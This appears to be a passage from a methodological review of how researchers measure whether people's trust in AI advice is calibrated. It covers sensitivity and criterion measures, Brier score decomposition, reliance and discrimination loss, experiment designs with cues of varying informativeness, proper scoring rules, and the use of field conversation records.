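Imagine that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the user, who follows everything above some cut-off. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and measures discrimination. The criterion (*c*) is the position of the cut-off, and measures the user's general readiness to follow advice. If *H* is the share of right advice the user follows and *M* the share of wrong advice, then

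d′ = z(H) − z(M)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(M))

where *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means that the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means that the user leans towards following advice.

Mishra and colleagues did not report these measures for their used-car experiment, but they published the rates needed to calculate them. Their plainest interface showed only an overall verdict, while the richest added the separate assessments and written explanations.

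| | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The criterion moved a long way, while sensitivity hardly changed. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −0.2 to 0.3, so the data are consistent with a small loss, no change or a modest gain. The interval for the change in the criterion would run from about −0.4 to −0.1. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.31 and only the criterion had moved, people would have decided correctly 65.8% of the time. Greater readiness to follow the AI could therefore explain about four points of the five-point rise in accuracy.

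Mishra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a simpler method. The share of correct advice that people followed rose by 9.6 points, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell by 8.4 points. These changes are nearly equal in size, as the researchers would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often.

Sensitivity has a serious weakness in a one-step experiment like this one, because it also reflects how good people are at the task. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree with 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Their sensitivity is 0.51, which is higher than the two groups' values of 0.31 and 0.38, so those values might reflect only what participants knew about cars.

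When a study records people's first answers, researchers can calculate sensitivity from only the cases where those answers disagreed with the advice. In the badge example, sensitivity is then 0 both before and after the badge, as it should be for someone who switches at random. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, it is about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with highlighted words. Sensitivity calculated this way still depends partly on how well people judge their own first answers. Someone who knows when their first answer was a guess will switch in the right cases without examining the advice.

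The calculation also needs many cases of wrong advice. If a person sees only four wrong answers and follows all of them, *M* is 100% and *z* is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the figure or combine several people's data. The formulas assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they seem, which may be false if wrong advice is sometimes absurd and sometimes very persuasive.

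### Calibration of stated beliefs

None of these behavioural measures shows how much people believe the advice. Someone who follows an answer might think it 55% or 99% likely to be right. Researchers can measure this by asking people, after each piece of advice, how likely they think it is to be right, from 0% to 100%.

Researchers can then plot a calibration curve, which groups the answers by how likely people thought the AI was to be right and shows how often it was right in each group. If people are calibrated, the AI is right in about 70% of the cases they rated at 70%, and the points lie along the diagonal. If it is right in only 50% of those cases, people trust it too much at that level.

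The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used in their debate experiment, puts all this in one number, with lower scores being better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated belief in each group and the share of right answers in it. Lower is better, despite the name, because it measures error. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. It is high when people give clearly different ratings to right and wrong answers. Both averages weight groups by size. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

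Suppose four people rate 100 answers from that AI. Two give every answer the same rating. The other two sort the answers into halves, with the AI right 90% of the time in one half and 50% in the other.

| The person's ratings | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 85% for every answer | 0.023 | 0 | 0.233 |
| 90% for the better half, 50% for the worse | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
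| 100% for the better half, 70% for the worse | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.195 |

The first person is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are doubtful. The last overestimates the AI by 15 points on average but still gets a better Brier score than the first, because they know which answers are more doubtful. Telling the last person the AI's true accuracy could correct their ratings, but the first person already knows it and needs a cue that differs between right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured these two problems separately, using calibration error and AUC.

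Calibration curves need a lot of data. With 16 answers per person and ten groups, most groups would contain only one or two answers. Small groups make both reliability and resolution look larger than they are. Pooling participants gives bigger groups but can hide individual errors. If one person gives a 70% rating to AI answers that are right 50% of the time, and another gives the same rating to answers that are right 90% of the time, their pooled ratings look perfectly calibrated.

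Stated beliefs also don't determine what people do. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and gave a yes-or-no prediction. No consistent rule linked the two. A cue could therefore improve people's stated beliefs without improving their decisions.

### The cost of each kind of error

Guo and colleagues measure both problems by what they cost, such as the number of right answers or the amount of money lost. They define the level of reliance as the switching rate and compare the user's actual score, *B*, with two ideals. *R* is the score of an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the available information in every disagreement. *Rₘ* is the best score an ideal user could get while switching as often as the real user does. The total loss then has two parts:

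R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B)

The loss has two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the badge example, an ideal user who could work out who was right in every disagreement with the AI would score 92, missing only the eight questions that both got wrong.

| | Before the badge | After the badge |
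|---|---|---|
| Ideal score (R) | 92 | 92 |
| Ideal score at the user's switching rate (Rₘ) | 82 | 91 |
| Actual score (B) | 70 | 75 |
| Reliance loss | 10 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 16 |

The badge raised the user's switching rate from 50% to 75%, close to the ideal of 73%, which almost eliminated the reliance loss. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from poor discrimination, so a second badge would be pointless. Discrimination loss grew even though the user was no worse at judging advice, because choosing at random leads to a larger loss at the new switching rate. Discrimination loss therefore measures how much is lost through poor discrimination, whereas sensitivity is meant to measure skill directly.

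To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add. This maximum is the gap between *R* and the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always keeping the first answer. Here the gap is 92 − 80 = 12 points. If the gap is close to zero, even an ideal user could hardly beat the better simple policy.

Guo and colleagues found that problem when they reanalysed a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both would barely have beaten the AI alone. Still, people who saw the AI's accuracy lost less through poor discrimination than people who saw highlighted words in the review, although reliance losses were similar. This is surprising because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. It might help people decide how sure they need to be before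 overriding the AI.

They also reanalysed the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations didn't help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, teaching people to trust the AI less overall would have barely improved their performance.

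In the experiment on predicting arrests, people either saw the AI's advice immediately or made their own prediction first. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

All three experiments used AI systems that are now outdated, but the method doesn't depend on which system is used. It requires knowing how well an ideal user could have done, which is hard to establish when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that an ideal user could learn from each case which answer was right. This can make discrimination loss look too large, because some errors are impossible to foresee. For example, no one can be certain from a defendant's file whether that person will be arrested again. Guo and colleagues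 also tried a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and report that their conclusions held.

The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who combines the two into a better answer. Discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. People who misjudged the AI may need better information about it, while those who misjudged themselves may need feedback on their own answers.

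Apart from trust questionnaires, agreement and switching rates, and the weight of advice, all of these measures require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly used them on classification tasks, which have right answers, but that generative AI often produces answers with no fixed standard of correctness. A user who accepts a chatbot's summary of a contract, rewrites one clause and overlooks a missing one has relied on it both well and badly, so the case would not fit any of the eight outcomes.

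## Designing an experiment that can show calibration

Even a good measure can't show calibration if calibrated and uncalibrated users would behave the same way in the experiment. Suppose a cue appears mostly with correct advice, and people who see it follow the advice more often. They may have learned that the cue is informative, or it may reassure them whether or not it is informative. To find out which, researchers have to vary how informative the cue is and see whether people's trust changes with it.

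### Three versions of one cue

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Researchers show the same questions and answers to three groups of people, but put a blue mark beside a different set of 50 answers for each group.

| | Mark mostly on right answers | Mark placed at random | Mark mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 50 with the mark | 45 | 30 | 15 |
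| Right answers among the 50 without it | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio of the mark | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |

Suppose four users know nothing about the questions themselves. Each follows advice they think is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise picks the other answer. The table shows how likely each user thinks the advice is to be right, with and without the mark, and how many of their 100 decisions are correct.

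| User | Mark mostly on right answers | Mark placed at random | Mark mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% with, 30% without; 80 correct | 60% with, 60% without; 60 correct | 30% with, 90% without; 80 correct |
| Always trusts the mark | 90% with, 30% without; 80 correct | 90% with, 30% without; 50 correct | 90% with, 30% without; 20 correct |
| Always distrusts the mark | 30% with, 90% without; 20 correct | 30% with, 90% without; 50 correct | 30% with, 90% without; 80 correct |
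| Ignores the mark | 60% with, 60% without; 60 correct | 60% with, 60% without; 60 correct | 60% with, 60% without; 60 correct |

In any single condition, one of the other users behaves exactly like the calibrated one. When the mark is mostly on right answers, for example, someone who always trusts it behaves as a calibrated user would. Average trust doesn't distinguish the users either, because all four expect 60% of the advice to be right in every condition.

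Any two conditions would be enough to pick out the calibrated user from these four, but real people are less consistent, so the third condition is useful. Someone might learn to follow a good mark and do the opposite of what a bad one suggests, but still see patterns in a random one. Someone else might stop trusting a bad mark without learning to do the opposite.

The experiment should also vary the AI's accuracy, since trust that stays the same when accuracy changes isn't calibrated. Suppose the AI now gets 80 questions right, and the first version of the mark still appears on 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones. Advice with the mark is then right 96% of the time, and advice without it 53%. A calibrated user should now follow both, though with much less confidence in the unmarked advice, while someone who had only learned to override unmarked advice would keep overriding it.

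With a simulated AI, researchers can also rotate which questions get wrong advice and which get the mark. Without rotation, the marked questions may be easier than the others, a problem that affected several of the experiments described earlier.

Participants must also have some way of knowing how informative the mark is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best choice from the information provided. Of the 39 studies they examined that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Researchers can meet it by stating the rates in advance, which tests whether people use what they know, or by giving feedback, which tests whether they can learn.

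### Experiments that changed what confidence meant

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) came close to this design, using an AI's stated confidence as the cue. On each of 50 trials, 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's choice of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that choice, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned the answer. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time for everyone.

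| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence. They found it much harder to adjust when confidence was reversed, so that high confidence was a reason for distrust. By the end, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups. According to a model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the data, these people had on average stopped giving the confidence figure any weight. They seem to have recognised that high confidence was no reason for trust, but not that it was a reason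 for distrust. However, an average near zero could also come from a mix of people who still followed the figure and others who had begun to reverse it.

These conditions were close to ideal for learning. Someone who used the confidence figures perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, whereas real models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less clearly. Participants also had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. No group saw confidence figures that were unrelated to accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to ignore a worthless cue.

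In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

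The aid is long outdated, but the experiment is unusual in finding both better estimates and better performance. But it only compared an informative cue with no cue, so the pilots might have followed wrong confidence updates just as readily.

Another simulator experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows why that matters. Its 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each, some with no aid and the rest with an aid whose accuracy varied. Accurate information helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The loss was particularly large when the aid told them what to do instead of describing the state of the aircraft.

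### Learning from feedback

When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the opposite answer. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in their first two experiments, which used GPT-4.5, a model that has since been withdrawn. Over four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant on a question they felt unsure about.

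| Chatbot's record | Persuaded in the fifth conversation, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth conversation, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no measurable difference. Feedback made people more discriminating, but most of those who learned that the chatbot had failed all four times still accepted its fifth answer. Four trials may be too few to learn such an odd pattern.

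Trust in the chatbot also started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. Researchers therefore need to measure trust before any feedback, or they may mistake a high starting point for something people learned. A separate test phase without feedback would then show what people had learned without teaching them more.

The order of successes and failures also matters. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a system that fell from 100% to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that stayed at 80%. People also didn't fully recognize the improvement when a system rose to 80%. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that confident but wrong answers reduced people's trust and later performance, while correct but unconfident answers had much less effect. An experiment that only lowers an AI's accuracy could therefore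 exaggerate how quickly people adjust, so accuracy should change in both directions.

Asking people for their beliefs after every trial can give a misleading picture of what they learn. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials from 240 people, who learned after each trial whether an AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

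People may have learned nothing on those trials, but many of the changes should have been tiny even if they were learning. Suppose someone gives the AI an 80% chance of being right, and this belief carries as much weight as ten earlier observations. A right answer should raise the estimate to 82%, which anyone who rounds to the nearest five would still report as 80%. A wrong answer should lower it to 73%. Consistent with this, ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

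On average, ratings moved about half as far as the statistical benchmark implied, which looks like slow learning. The ratings that did change moved 95% as far as the benchmark implied. Biswas and colleagues warn against taking the 95% figure as proof of nearly ideal learning, because it leaves out every case in which a rating stayed the same. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing ratings over blocks of trials and checking them against what people do.

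### Paying for honest probabilities

People also need a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and the researchers deduct the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Saying 70% would lose 0.42 points on average, but saying 100% would lose only 0.30, so the person scores better by exaggerating. If the researchers square the gap, as the Brier score does, saying 70% loses 0.21 points on average and saying 100% still loses 0.30. Scoring rules are called "proper" if people can expect their best score when they report what they believe.

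Few experiments pay people this way. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of decisions made with AI, none later than 2023. Of these, 52 paid bonuses, most commonly for accuracy, and the review gives one example of payment by Brier score. The researchers in that study explained the rule to participants and tested their understanding, which is important because a proper rule encourages honesty only in people who know how it works. Even then, the rule does little to discourage rounding, since someone who believes 73% and says 70% loses less than a thousandth of a point on average.

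### Enough wrong advice

Calibration shows mainly in how people treat wrong advice, and a good AI gives little of it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a cue reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they need about 390 decisions about wrong advice in each group. If each person sees four wrong answers, each group needs roughly 100 people, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

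The three-condition design needs even more. When the mark is mostly on right answers, only five of the 40 wrong answers carry it, and only those five test whether people can resist a generally good cue. To collect 390 such decisions, researchers would need 78 people to answer all 100 questions. They would also need many different wrong answers, since hundreds of decisions about the same few questions reveal little about any others.

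Making the AI wrong half the time is an easier solution, and many of the experiments in earlier sections used it. But people who receive feedback will learn to distrust such an AI, so their behaviour may not carry over to one that is right 95% of the time. Testing a realistic level of accuracy alongside a lower one would show how much the AI's accuracy changes their behaviour.

### Stakes and participants

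It is unclear whether higher stakes would change the results. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least over a small range. Li and Steyvers paid one cent per correct answer, far less than people have at stake in a diagnosis or a tax bill.

Participants often differ from real users as well. In the 96 trust-calibration studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, few participants were experts even when the task called for expertise. Only two of the studies concerned medicine, and none was a field study.

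Real stakes are hard to combine with the three-condition design, because researchers should not plant wrong advice or misleading cues in the care of actual patients. Past cases with known outcomes and flight simulators avoid that danger and still let professionals do familiar work, although a pilot who stalls in a simulator is not at risk of physical harm.

### What field records add

Records of real conversations show people asking their own questions for their own reasons, though they can't replace such experiments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 AI answers and the replies that followed, from two collections of conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model sorted the replies in the 368,644 cases where the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it. In 28.7% of these replies,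 users asked for evidence or confirmation (checking) or disputed the answer (challenging).

The records also contain the cues people encountered. Web addresses appeared in only 1.33% of these answers, so an experiment in which every answer comes with three links tests a cue that was rare in these conversations. Phrases that invoked research, experts or another authority appeared in 31.9%, but that figure is probably too high, because about a third of the phrases examined in a small check did not really refer to an authority.

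Cues also had different associations in different settings. When users wanted technical help, they tended to check more and challenge less if an answer expressed uncertainty. Visible reasoning text was associated more with challenging than checking in one collection, and more with checking in the other. The two collections differ in their users, AI models and record formats, so this apparent reversal could have several causes. The study also can't show that any cue caused a reply, since uncertain answers may follow harder questions.

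The records lack most of what a calibration study needs. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the AI's answers were right, so a user who challenged one may have been correcting an error or rejecting good advice. They counted users who moved on as accepting the answer, even if those users privately doubted it, looked it up elsewhere or later decided against it. The analysis also excludes the last answer in each conversation because it received no reply, though the user may have acted on that one.

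Researchers could fill some of these gaps by grading a sample of answers for accuracy, asking users at the time how likely they thought each answer was to be right, and contacting them later to ask what they did. Rating the answers might make people more careful, so a comparison group should receive only the follow-up question.

### When there is no agreed answer

All of this requires questions that have a right answer. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback on career or dietary advice may come late, and that the result of a job application depends on many things besides the advice. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never be settled.

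People still form impressions of accuracy when the task is partly a matter of opinion. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people correct an AI's work in three experiments. In one, they corrected the boxes it had drawn around objects in photographs. In the others, they adjusted its list of the words that best indicated a text's topic, a more subjective task. The AI's accuracy stayed the same, but people thought it got worse at finding objects and better at classifying texts.

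Mistakes may be harder to notice, or easier to forgive, when there is no clear standard. The tasks also differed in format, since one used pictures and the others used text. The AI in the text task could still name the wrong topic, so the experiments don't cover advice that has no right answer.

Hullman and colleagues require, at minimum, that researchers be able to score the quality of decisions consistently across participants, which rules out studies of emotional responses, for example. For advice about whether to move to another city for a job, researchers could score the factual parts, such as rents and salaries, and make no claim about calibration for the rest.

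Another option is to use expert opinion as the standard, as the used-car experiment did, and ask participants how likely a panel of experts is to endorse the advice. Their estimates can be checked against the panel's verdict, so a proper scoring rule can reward honest ones. But this method measures how well participants predict experts, who may disagree or share a bias.

Trust is defined by whether a system will help someone reach their own goals, which suggests a more personal standard. Researchers could ask people to state and rank their goals before they see the advice, then ask months later how far each goal had been met. The experiment on advisers' reasons began in a similar way, with a questionnaire about values. Two people could then fairly get different scores for following the same advice. But advice can change what people want. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to move to a new city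 may come to value it partly to justify the decision, so the later ratings should refer to the goals they wrote down at the start.
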